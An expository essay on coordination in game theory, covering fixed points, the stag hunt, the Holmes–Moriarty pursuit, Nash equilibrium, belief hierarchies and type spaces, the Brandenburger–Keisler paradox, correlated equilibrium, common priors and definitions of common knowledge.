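# Coordination between agents whose readings of a situation depend on each other

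## How each agent's reading of a situation comes to depend on the other's

Game theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies interdependent decisions, in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane face such a decision, as do two firms setting prices in the same market or two computer programs bidding in the same auction. Each driver has to predict the other, who is also trying to predict her. This makes the decision harder in one respect than an ordinary decision under uncertainty, such as whether to pack an umbrella for a hike, because the weather will be the same whatever the hiker predicts.

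Most of game theory starts from a complete description of the situation, listing the parties, their options and the results, and works out how sensible parties would act in it. It also assumes that all the players share this description. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that players' conceptions of their situation should instead arise from their dealings with one another. For example, when two colleagues begin a piece of work together, one may see it as a joint effort and the other as two separate jobs with the same deadline. Each will keep or drop his reading partly according to how he thinks the other sees the work.

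### Two maps

An agent is anything that chooses between actions for the sake of some result, whether a person, a firm or a program. Its *characterisation* is its description of its own situation: the actions it takes to be possible, what it expects them to pay, what kind of occasion it takes this to be, and how it thinks the other agent sees all of this. The last item causes the difficulty. Write c₁ for the first agent's characterisation and c₂ for the second's. Mutual dependence then comes to two equations:

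c₁ = f₁(c₂)

c₂ = f₂(c₁)

The rule f₁ determines which characterisation the first agent should hold, given the second agent's, and f₂ does the same in the other direction.

This is an idealisation, since each agent has to infer the other's characterisation from behaviour. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey how AI programs do this. They define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the other's next action, its goal, or whether it is "aggressive" or "defensive". Early methods took the other agent's behaviour as fixed. In that case c₂ is a constant, only the first equation matters, and the modeller just needs enough data. The two characterisations depend on each other when the other agent is also building models and acting on them.

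When each agent's reading depends on the other's, substituting c₂ = f₂(c₁) into c₁ = f₁(c₂) gives c₁ = f₁(f₂(c₁)). Substituting again gives c₁ = f₁(f₂(f₁(f₂(c₁)))), and this can be repeated without end. This is the *regress*, or in words, "what I think, what I think you think, what I think you think I think".

No agent can write the whole series out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make a related point about a single agent and its world. Someone playing a video game stands outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in his head, but an agent that lives inside its environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Two agents that each tried to carry a complete working copy of the other would be in a worse position still. The first agent's copy of the second would have to contain a copy of the first, with its own copy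 of the second inside, and so each agent would have to be larger than itself. (A program can refer to another program's text, or even to its own, without unpacking it like this, which turns out to be useful.)

The agents may not need the endless series, because a finite pair of characterisations can replace it. A *fixed point* is a pair that satisfies both equations at once, so substituting it into them always returns the same pair. Each characterisation is the right response to the other, so neither agent has a reason to change. Whether a fixed point exists depends on f₁ and f₂, and even very small games show how much the results can differ.

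### The stag hunt

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that is higher for results the player likes better. A player's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice between actions with set probabilities, such as deciding by the roll of a die. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies, mixed or not, in which each is a best response to the others. It is the best-known kind of fixed point and concerns what the agents do.

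In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Their interests conflict, but there is no regress. Neither player needs an opinion about what the other will do, so f₁ and f₂ each give the same answer for every input.

The *stag hunt* is the opposite case. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Suppose each agent gets 4 if both choose joint work, but an agent who chooses it when the other doesn't gets 0. An agent who works alone always gets 3. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

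| | Second agent joins | Second agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the first agent thinks the second will join with probability p. Joining then yields 4p on average, and working alone yields 3. Joining is better if p is above 3/4, working alone is better if p is below 3/4, and the two are equal at exactly 3/4.

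This gives three fixed points, at which each agent joins with probability 0, 3/4 or 1. At 0 both work alone and at 1 both join, each because the other does. At 3/4 each agent gets 3 on average from either action and is therefore willing to randomise. The fixed point at 3/4 is a poor arrangement because in three cases out of eight exactly one agent joins and gets nothing, and on average neither earns more than by working alone.

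The two outer fixed points correspond to two readings of the occasion, "a joint task" and "each for himself". The payoffs don't settle which is correct. Agents who share a reading make it true by acting on it. If both read the occasion as a joint task, both join and receive 4 each. If both read it as each for himself, both stay away and receive 3 each, and neither sees what joining would have brought. Only a mismatch gives either agent reason to reconsider, because an agent who joins alone gets 0 and learns that his partner read the occasion differently.

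The threshold is also high enough that an agent who thinks the other has a two in three chance of joining should still stay at home, because joining has an expected payoff of only about 2.7. So two agents may both prefer the joint task and believe the other will probably come, yet both reasonably stay at home.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Economic theorists of Oskar Morgenstern's day often assumed that people in a market foresee the future perfectly. In a 1935 essay, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium", Morgenstern, an economist, argued that this idea contradicts itself because it leads to a regress. He illustrated the problem with a story from Conan Doyle, which Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) reproduces. Sherlock Holmes takes the train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire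 a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the intermediate station, a Holmes who foresaw that would have stayed on the train to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern wrote that this chain can "never be broken by an act of knowledge", but only by an arbitrary decision, which the other party would also have to foresee. He thought the problem was worse with more than two people, as in a market.

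Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later assigned numbers to the story's possible outcomes in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Carter (1988) reprints these numbers in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They are Moriarty's payoffs, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible. Each man's gain is exactly the other's loss, so game theorists call the game *zero-sum*.

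| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

If the two men meet, Moriarty kills Holmes, which is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Holmes reaches Dover unharmed, he escapes to the Continent and Moriarty loses 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on, Holmes is alive but still in England, and von Neumann and Morgenstern count this as 0.

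If both men go to Dover, Holmes would rather be at Canterbury. If Holmes goes to Canterbury, Moriarty would rather be there too. Holmes then prefers Dover, Moriarty follows him there, and they are back where they started. In each of the four possible outcomes, one of the men wishes he had chosen the other station. As long as each has to choose a definite station, there is no fixed point, and to that extent Morgenstern was right.

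Letting both men choose at random resolves this. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability h. Moriarty's expected payoff is 100h if he goes to Dover and −50h + 100(1 − h), or 100 − 150h, if he gets off at Canterbury. The two are equal when h = 0.4. If h is higher, Moriarty should always go to Dover, and if it is lower, he should always get off at Canterbury. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability m. Holmes's expected loss is 150m − 50 at Dover and 100 − 100m at Canterbury, and these are equal when m = 0.6. The only fixed point has Moriarty going to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48 percent of the time, and Holmes reaches the Continent 16 percent of the time. In the remaining 36 percent, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover. Moriarty's average payoff is 40.

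Each man's probabilities are the ones that leave the other man indifferent between his options. The exact figures shouldn't be given much weight, because they depend on payoffs that are, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out, a matter of subjective choice. If Moriarty's payoff when Holmes escapes to the Continent is −100 instead of −50, both men still have to randomize, but Moriarty should now go to Dover two times in three and Holmes one time in three.

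Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes is 48 percent dead by the time his train leaves London. They also recalled Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the journey was unnecessary, because the loser could be determined before it began. Carter objects that this confuses the odds with the outcome. His complaint seems slightly unfair to the "48 percent" remark, which describes a moment before either man has reached a station. But he is surely right about the journey, because the fixed point determines only the probabilities of the possible outcomes, not which one occurs. Conan Doyle's story has one of those outcomes, in which Holmes gets off early and watches Moriarty's train go past.

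Matching pennies is the same game without the story. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a coin from the other if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Best responses cycle as they do on the Dover line, and because the payoffs are symmetrical, the only fixed point has both players choosing heads half the time.

### Why mixing always produces a fixed point

Holmes's game has an equilibrium once the players may mix, and Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that the same is true of every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions. Nash says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself.

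Holmes's game can be drawn as a square, with the probability that Holmes goes to Dover along the bottom and the probability that Moriarty does up the side. Without mixing, only the four corners are possible, and best responses lead from corner to corner. Mixing lets the agents be anywhere in the square. Moriarty's best response is on the bottom edge when Holmes's probability is under 0.4 and on the top edge when it is over 0.4. At exactly 0.4, Moriarty does equally well with either action, so every mixture is also a best response, and a vertical line joins the two pieces of his graph. Holmes's graph has a similar step, with a horizontal line at height 0.6. The equilibrium is the point where these two lines cross, and without them the graphs would not meet.

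Nash got the general result from a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani about maps that send each point of a space to a *set* of points, as a best-response map does whenever there are ties. The theorem requires a closed and bounded space that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The square and the space of mixed strategies in any finite game both qualify, but the square's four corners alone do not. Each set of responses must also contain at least one point and be convex, meaning that it includes the straight line between any two of its members. Sets of mixed best responses are convex because an expected payoff is an average, so any blend of two strategies that tie for best also ties for best. Finally, if a series of responses are each best against the corresponding situations in another series, and both series approach a limit, the limiting response must be best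 in the limiting situation. This holds because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. When all these conditions hold, at least one point lies in its own set of responses, and that point is an equilibrium.

In the mixed equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. As long as Moriarty keeps to 0.6, Holmes does equally well on average at either station, so he has no positive reason to keep to 0.4 and would lose nothing by simply going to Dover. But if Holmes used any other probability and Moriarty learned of it, Moriarty would exploit it. Some theorists therefore prefer to interpret the probabilities as each man's beliefs about what the other will do, rather than as a description of how he randomizes his own choice.

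### Existing, being the one chosen, and being within reach

The economist David Glasner, who writes Uneasy Money, responds to Morgenstern's paradox by following a reply that Friedrich Hayek gave in 1937. Morgenstern had treated correct foresight as a superhuman power that would bring about equilibrium if only people had it. Hayek instead made it part of the definition of equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans rest on expectations that fit everyone else's plans. The definition does not specify how people came to have those expectations. Correct foresight is therefore impossible where there is no equilibrium, and Glasner thinks that this is all the Holmes story shows if one rules out mixing. He seems to go too far in tying the mixed solution to repeated encounters, since it also works when each man rolls a die just once, provided that each has the other's probabilities right.

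Hayek's reply frees the notion of equilibrium from contradiction, but it does so by giving up any claim that agents will reach it. Nash's theory doesn't show that they will, either. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951) assumes that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". So a proof that a fixed point exists doesn't establish which one the agents will settle on if there are several, or whether they can reach any of them from where they start.

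In a two-player zero-sum game, it hardly matters which equilibrium the agents settle on, because, as Nash noted, each agent's expected payoff is the same in all of them. It matters a good deal in the stag hunt, where each agent gets 4 in one equilibrium and 3 in the others. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a case with far more equilibria in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win tries to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", rather than picking the faces that he or most people find prettiest. Keynes called such anticipation the third degree and believed that some people practise the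 fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Experimenters have since measured how far people really go.

The regress here has the same form as Morgenstern's, but Keynes's readers have many possible places to stop, whereas Holmes and Moriarty have no definite pair of actions on which to stop. If all the readers send in the same six faces, each has matched the average exactly and none could do better by changing, whichever six they are. There are about 1.2 billion ways to pick six faces from a hundred, so there are at least that many fixed points, most of which have nothing to do with beauty.

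The parallel with the stock market is loose, since shares eventually pay dividends and photographs don't. But Keynes's argument requires only that investors expect to sell before then. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment one believes to be worth 30 if one also expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. In his account, prices stay steady in practice because investors follow a convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have a particular reason to expect a change. This convention serves each investor well as long as the others follow it. Keynes thought it arbitrary and precarious, and he expected valuations based on it to change violently when opinion shifts.

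Agents may be unable to reach a fixed point even when one exists, as a simple adjustment process shows. Suppose two agents take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. In the stag hunt, if the first agent starts by putting the chance that the other will join at 0.8, he joins, the other joins in reply, and they stay there. If he starts at 0.7, he works alone, the other does the same, and they stay there too, each getting 3 instead of 4. The third equilibrium, at 3/4, is unstable, since the smallest error in either direction sends the pair to one of the other two. Holmes and Moriarty have exactly one equilibrium, but under this process the two never reach it and instead cycle through the same four cells indefinitely.

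## Beliefs about beliefs, and when they are in equilibrium

Ann and Bob are the two agents in the stag hunt. Ann should join if she thinks the chance that Bob will join is above 3/4, but estimating that chance leads her into the regress. Game theorists call her series of beliefs, about Bob, about his beliefs and so on, a *hierarchy of beliefs*, and they have found a way to write all of it in a small table.

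### The first three levels

Ann's first-order belief is one number, the probability that Bob will join.

Ann's second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of an action Bob might take and his estimate of the chance that Ann will join. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explains why the action and the estimate have to stay together. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to join or work alone, and that his estimate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If she thinks he joins when his estimate is 0.9, she considers him rational, since 0.9 is above the threshold. If she thinks he joins when his estimate is 0.1, she considers him irrational. Her separate beliefs about his action and his estimate are the same in both cases, so only the distribution over pairs determines whether she considers him rational.

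Her third-order belief adds Bob's own second-order belief to each Bob she imagines, including every Ann that he imagines, with her action and her estimate of him. Write S for the set of actions, and Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. The three levels then belong to these sets:

first order: Δ(S)

second order: Δ(S × Δ(S))

third order: Δ(S × Δ(S) × Δ(S × Δ(S)))

Δ(S) is a line from 0 to 1. The next set consists of distributions over two copies of that line, and the third consists of distributions over a much larger space.

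### Harsanyi's types

In three papers from 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing out the levels. He was studying games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. He gave each player a set of possible *types*, each a label for everything the player knows and believes, including beliefs about the other player's type. Harsanyi's types fix the player's payoffs but not the action. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger let the type fix the action too, which is convenient here.

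Suppose Ann and Bob can each be hopeful or wary. Hopeful types join and wary types work alone. Each row below gives the probabilities that one type of Ann assigns to Bob's types, and Bob's types have the same beliefs about Ann's types.

| | Bob is hopeful and joins | Bob is wary and works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is hopeful and joins** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Ann is wary and works alone** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

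Hopeful Ann's whole hierarchy of beliefs can be worked out from this table. At the first level, she gives a 0.8 chance to Bob joining. At the second, she gives 0.8 to the case where Bob joins and thinks her chance of joining is 0.8, and 0.2 to the case where he works alone and thinks her chance is 0.2. At the third, she thinks that if Bob joins, he gives 0.8 to the case where she joins and thinks his chance of joining is 0.8, and 0.2 to the case where she works alone and thinks his chance is 0.2. If Bob works alone, she thinks he reverses the probabilities of those two cases. Every higher level follows from the table in the same way.

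All four types are rational, because joining yields an average of 3.2 for a hopeful type and 0.8 for a wary one, while working alone yields a certain 3. But averages over beliefs can mislead. When Ann is hopeful, her average estimate of Bob's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is below the threshold. She is still right to join, because she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that Bob is hopeful and will therefore join.

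The definitions are circular, since hopeful Ann's beliefs refer to hopeful Bob, whose beliefs refer back to hopeful Ann. This circularity is harmless, like that of the equations c₁ = f₁(c₂) and c₂ = f₂(c₁), and the table is a solution.

### A space that holds every hierarchy

The table has no room for an Ann who puts Bob's chance at 0.7. An analyst who relies on a particular set of types may therefore be excluding beliefs without meaning to. A set of types T that left nothing out would satisfy

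T ≅ Δ(S × T)

The sign ≅ means that each type would correspond to exactly one distribution over the other agent's actions and types, and each such distribution to exactly one type, with small changes on either side corresponding to small changes on the other. This is again a fixed point, but the unknown is now the whole set of types.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed such a set, known as the *universal type space*, in 1985, following earlier work by other mathematicians. Siniscalchi describes a simpler construction that Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel used in 1993. They begin with every possible sequence of first-order belief, second-order belief and so on. Most of these sequences contradict themselves. Ann's second-order belief covers both Bob's action and his estimate, so it implies a probability that he will join, which may differ from her first-order belief. If her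 first-order belief is 0.8 and her second-order belief implies 0.6, she should join according to one and work alone according to the other, so we cannot tell whether she is rational. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore keep only *coherent* hierarchies, in which each level agrees with the levels below it.

Andrey Kolmogorov proved that consistent distributions of this kind can be combined into a single one, so each coherent hierarchy amounts to one belief about Bob's action and his entire hierarchy. But a coherent Ann might still think that Bob is incoherent. Brandenburger and Dekel remove the hierarchies in which she allows for this, then those in which she thinks Bob might allow for it about her, and so on. The hierarchies that survive every round satisfy the equation. They form a type space, and every other type space that meets the same technical conditions fits inside it in exactly one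 way.

The universal space answers the worry about excluded beliefs, at least for agents who agree on which actions exist, but it is little help to an agent that has to calculate. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, calls it correct in general but "useless for computation". Artificial agents that model each other usually stop after a few levels of beliefs about beliefs.

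### A two-person liar

Probability turns out to be a rather forgiving language for beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), used a plainer one, in which an agent simply considers some states of the other agent possible and rules out the rest. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if those are also the only states in which it is true, so that she considers possible all the states that fit the statement and no others. An assumption is thus her strongest belief, and all her other beliefs about Bob follow from it. The trouble comes from this sentence:

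*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob has assumed something true about her, so she doesn't believe his assumption is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then in her view he has assumed something false about her, so she does believe his assumption is wrong. Either case leads to its opposite, as with the liar's sentence "this sentence is false".

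Brandenburger and Keisler also prove the result without the imprecise word "wrong". Say that an agent *sees* a state of the other if he or she considers it possible. Let D be the statement "Ann believes that Bob doesn't see her", where "her" means the state she is actually in. Suppose that Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then she sees at least one state of Bob's, and in every state she sees, Bob sees exactly those states of Ann's in which D is true. If D is true of Ann, then Bob sees her in every state she sees, which contradicts D. If D is false, then Bob sees her in some state she sees, but he sees only states in which D is true, so D must be true, which is again a contradiction. Ann therefore cannot believe, in any state, that Bob assumes D. The proof has the form of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

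Every model of this kind therefore has a hole, meaning a statement about one agent that is true in some state but that the other agent never assumes. The hole is always one of a few short statements, such as "Bob considers everything possible" or D. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the same logical tools as the theorist who studies them, they can think about some things that they cannot assume.

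*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) shows that the paradox can be restated as a fixed-point theorem. Let q be the negation of D, so that q is true when Ann sees a state in which Bob sees her. Suppose that for every property p of Ann's states, there is a state in which she believes that Bob assumes p. By the reasoning above, p is true in that state exactly when q is. Take any operation O on statements and let p be O(q). In the corresponding state, q is true exactly when O(q) is, so O has a fixed point. But negation has no fixed point, because no statement is true exactly when it is false. So for at least one property p, there is no state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes p.

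The argument is a diagonal one, like Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members. It can be drawn as a table with a row and a column for each of Ann's states, and a tick wherever Ann, in the row's state, sees a Bob who sees the column's state. The statement q describes the ticks on the diagonal, and D swaps the diagonal's ticks and blanks. If Ann could believe that Bob assumes D, her row would match the reversed diagonal, and so would differ from itself where it crosses the diagonal. Abramsky and Zvesper reduce the two-person argument in this way to a one-person result that the mathematician F. William Lawvere published in 1969, and they extend it to longer chains of agents.

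*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares the paradox with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true even though the speaker cannot sensibly believe it. The two are alike in a generalised sense, but in the proof the difficulty there also comes from diagonalisation.

### Which languages fail

The results depend on what the agents can express. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (Meier, 2006) adds a case in which probabilities add up over finite collections of events but not necessarily over infinite ones. The table lists this result alongside those of Brandenburger and Keisler and those Siniscalchi surveys.

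| Language or kind of belief | Is there a model without holes? |
|---|---|
| Every set of states counts as a statement | No, because there are more sets than states |
| First-order logic ("and", "or", "not", "every", "some") about who considers what possible | No |
| Assumption without belief, if the language has a term for D | No |
| Belief without assumption | Yes, in the sense that agents can believe any statement that is true in some state |
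| Assumption by one agent only | Yes, Ann can assume anything about Bob if Bob need not be able to do the same |
| First-order logic with belief and assumption but without "not" | Yes |
| Ordinary probability, under mild technical conditions | Yes |
| Finitely additive probability | Yes, with limits on which sets have a probability; no, if every set must have one |
| Knowledge, with no further conditions | No |

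Removing "not" works because the agents can then express q but cannot express D. Abramsky and Zvesper note that in a language without "not", making the input of an operation true in more cases never makes its output true in fewer. Such operations have fixed points under quite general conditions, so the diagonal argument produces a fixed point rather than a contradiction.

The last row is a result that Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998. In their setting, an agent's information divides the possible worlds into cells, and the agent knows whatever is true throughout the cell that contains the actual world. The finite levels of such a hierarchy don't always determine the levels above them. Suppose that, for every n, Ann considers it possible that the first n statements in an endless list about Bob are all true. She may or may not consider it possible that the whole list is true. Two states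 can therefore agree at every finite level and differ at the first level after those. The same thing happens again further up, so the hierarchy never stops growing. With ordinary probability, the finite levels do determine the rest, because the probability that the whole list is true is the limit of the probabilities for the first n. Thomas Mariotti, Martin Meier and Michele Piccione showed in 2005 that topological conditions can make this true for possibility as well.

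The beliefs missing from a model matter little for two agents deciding whether to hunt together, since a small table of types is usually enough to describe the agents. They matter more to theorists whose proofs require every belief to be available. Brandenburger and Keisler mention two such results, both of which bear on why rational players who take turns would reason backwards from the end of the game.

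### What rationality alone implies

Suppose that Ann and Bob are both rational, that each believes the other is, that each believes the other believes this, and so on. Theorists call this *common belief in rationality*. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out which actions it allows, called *rationalizable* actions. To find them in a two-player game, one deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other player. In the smaller game that remains, some actions may no longer be best responses to any belief, so one deletes those too, and repeats until there are none left to delete.

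In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round of elimination removes cooperation. In the stag hunt, elimination removes nothing, because each action is a best response to the belief that the other agent will choose it too, and an agent can justify that belief by believing that the other expects the same of them. Holmes and Moriarty each keep both stations because each station is a best response to a belief that can be justified in a similar way. Common belief in rationality even allows Ann to join the hunt because she expects Bob to join, while Bob stays out because he expects her to stay out. Ann then gets nothing, although both reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

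Moving to a richer set of types won't rule out any rationalizable outcomes. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) points out that adding belief hierarchies can only add such outcomes, for a version of rationalizability that allows for uncertainty about the game.

### What agents must know to be in Nash equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what extra knowledge would bring agents to a Nash equilibrium. They use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to". Their simplest observation is that if rational agents know their own payoffs and each other's actions, their actions are a Nash equilibrium by definition. The agents don't need to be sure that the others are rational. In one example, two players each know what the other will do and both choose rationally, although one of them thinks there is an even chance that the other is of an irrational type.

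Agents are usually unsure of each other's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger call an agent's probabilities for the other's actions a *conjecture*. They prove that if two agents both know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. If Ann gives some probability to an action of Bob's, that action must be a best response to his conjecture about her, because she knows that he is rational and knows his payoffs and his conjecture. The same holds for Ann's actions in Bob's conjecture, so the two conjectures meet the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

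In the stag hunt, suppose Ann's conjecture is that Bob will join with probability 0.8, and Bob knows this. He then knows that she will join, so his conjecture about her must be 1. If Ann knows that, she is sure that he will join too, which contradicts her conjecture of 0.8. When each knows the other's conjecture, the only possible conjectures are 0, 3/4 and 1, which are the three equilibria. Hopeful Ann can hold a conjecture of 0.8 because she doesn't know Bob's. She thinks his is 0.8 if he is hopeful and 0.2 if he is wary.

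The theorem also supports the reading of mixed strategies as beliefs, in which 0.4 is Moriarty's conjecture about Holmes.

Many theorists had supposed that Nash equilibrium requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger had each made similar claims, but they withdraw them in the paper because one level of knowledge is enough when there are two agents.

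With three or more agents, the conditions are stronger. The payoffs and the agents' rationality must still be known to all, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The agents must also have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. These conditions do more than stop two agents from disagreeing about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which everyone agrees about each individual and the result still isn't an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Matt can take a certain 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. If the coins are independent, the bet is worth 1.5 and he should take the 2. But Matt thinks the coins will match three times in four, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. His conjecture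 about each coin alone is the same as everyone else's, and the game, the conjectures and everyone's rationality are all common knowledge. Matt would not bet in any Nash equilibrium, and a common prior would rule out his doing so here.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as agents can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. They are also hard to meet, since people rarely know exactly what probabilities someone else has in mind. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of the story, but it shows that knowledge of a conjecture could come from a shared record of past behaviour, which two strangers starting a joint task would not have.

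### Correlated equilibrium

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) had earlier called the usual case for Nash equilibrium circular, because each player plays his part only if he believes the other will. He instead asked what follows if the players don't know each other's strategies and each chooses what is best given his information.

A *correlated equilibrium* is a broader kind of equilibrium that uses a chance device. The device picks a combination of actions and privately suggests to each player his own part in it. Its probabilities are a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from his suggestion while the others follow theirs. Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken, which can be pictured as two drivers meeting on a narrow lane.

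| | Second driver gives way | Second driver presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver presses on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device never suggests that both press on, and picks each of the other three cells with probability 1/3. A driver who is told to press on knows the other is giving way, so he gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by giving way. A driver who is told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or press on. Obeying gives him 4 on average, and pressing on would give him 3.5. So both obey, and each gets 5 on average. The game's three Nash equilibria give the drivers 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or 4⅔ each, and no lottery among them gives both drivers 5.

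Aumann's theorem is that the device is unnecessary. If the players have a common prior and each is rational in every state of the world, then their actions, viewed across all the states, already follow a correlated equilibrium. The private information that makes each player the type he is does the work of the suggestion. The hopeful and wary types are an example, because their beliefs can all come from one prior:

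| | Bob is hopeful | Bob is wary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is hopeful** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Ann is wary** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Ann learns that she is hopeful, the remaining probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add to 1. The same calculation gives the beliefs of the other three types. Each type does what is best for it, and in a fifth of cases exactly one agent joins.

### Where the common prior comes from

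With a common prior, the chance that exactly one agent joins in any correlated equilibrium of the stag hunt is at most 3/8, the figure for the mixed Nash equilibrium. Without a common prior there is no such limit. Ann may be certain that Bob will join because he expects her to join, while Bob is certain that Ann will stay at home because she expects him to stay at home. Both are rational and each believes the other is, yet Ann joins alone every time they play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, such agents still follow a correlated equilibrium, but a subjective one, in which each calculates with different probabilities.

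Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. The main objection to using it to explain coordination is that it assumes the agreement that needs explaining. In Aumann's model, a state of the world includes the players' own choices. If Ann and Bob share a prior over such states, they already agree on how often people in their position join and how often a hopeful person meets a wary one. Two people who have just met had no earlier time when they shared these views.

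Aumann replies that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information, which can be taken to include experience. On this view, Ann is more hopeful than Bob because she has met more cooperative colleagues, and he would think as she does if he had lived her life. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, defend Aumann's conclusion with a different argument and a weaker form of the assumption. They require that players' beliefs give an outsider no opportunity for a riskless profit. If Ann and Bob publicly offered different odds on the same event, a third person could bet with both of them and profit whatever happened.

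Nau and McCardle's argument seems convincing for traders in a market, who quote odds to outsiders, but less so for two colleagues, who don't. Aumann's reply is harder to assess, because one can always attribute a difference of opinion to some difference in experience. Even if he is right that Ann and Bob would agree if they had lived the same life, they have to act on the different experiences they have had, and neither knows quite how the other's differed. For two agents, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem doesn't require a common prior, but it does require each to know already what the other expects.

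## Common knowledge, and coordination when it is only approximate

Ann and Bob can each learn what the other expects by talking. If Bob tells Ann to her face that he will join the hunt, his plan becomes common knowledge between them. She knows it, he knows that she knows it, and so on at every level. People often have to manage with less, as when a message may not have arrived. In some games, agents with many of these levels of knowledge, but not all, should act as if they had hardly any.

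### Three definitions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Morris Friedell's mathematical treatment came before both. The logician Jon Barwise later distinguished three ways of defining common knowledge.

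One definition of common knowledge uses an endless list of statements. If E(p) means "everyone knows that p", then p is common knowledge when E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on are all true.

Another is a fixed point:

C(p) = E(p and C(p))

A statement p is common knowledge when everyone knows both that p is true and that p is common knowledge. This definition is circular, and it has more than one solution. A contradiction is a solution, for example, because nobody can know a contradiction, so both sides of the definition are false in every situation. Common knowledge is the solution that is true in the most situations. Such a solution always exists because making a statement true in additional situations never makes it known in fewer.

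Barwise's remaining definition refers to a shared situation. For example, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says, "It was my fault." The two are now in a situation that includes the apology and the fact that both know they are in that situation.

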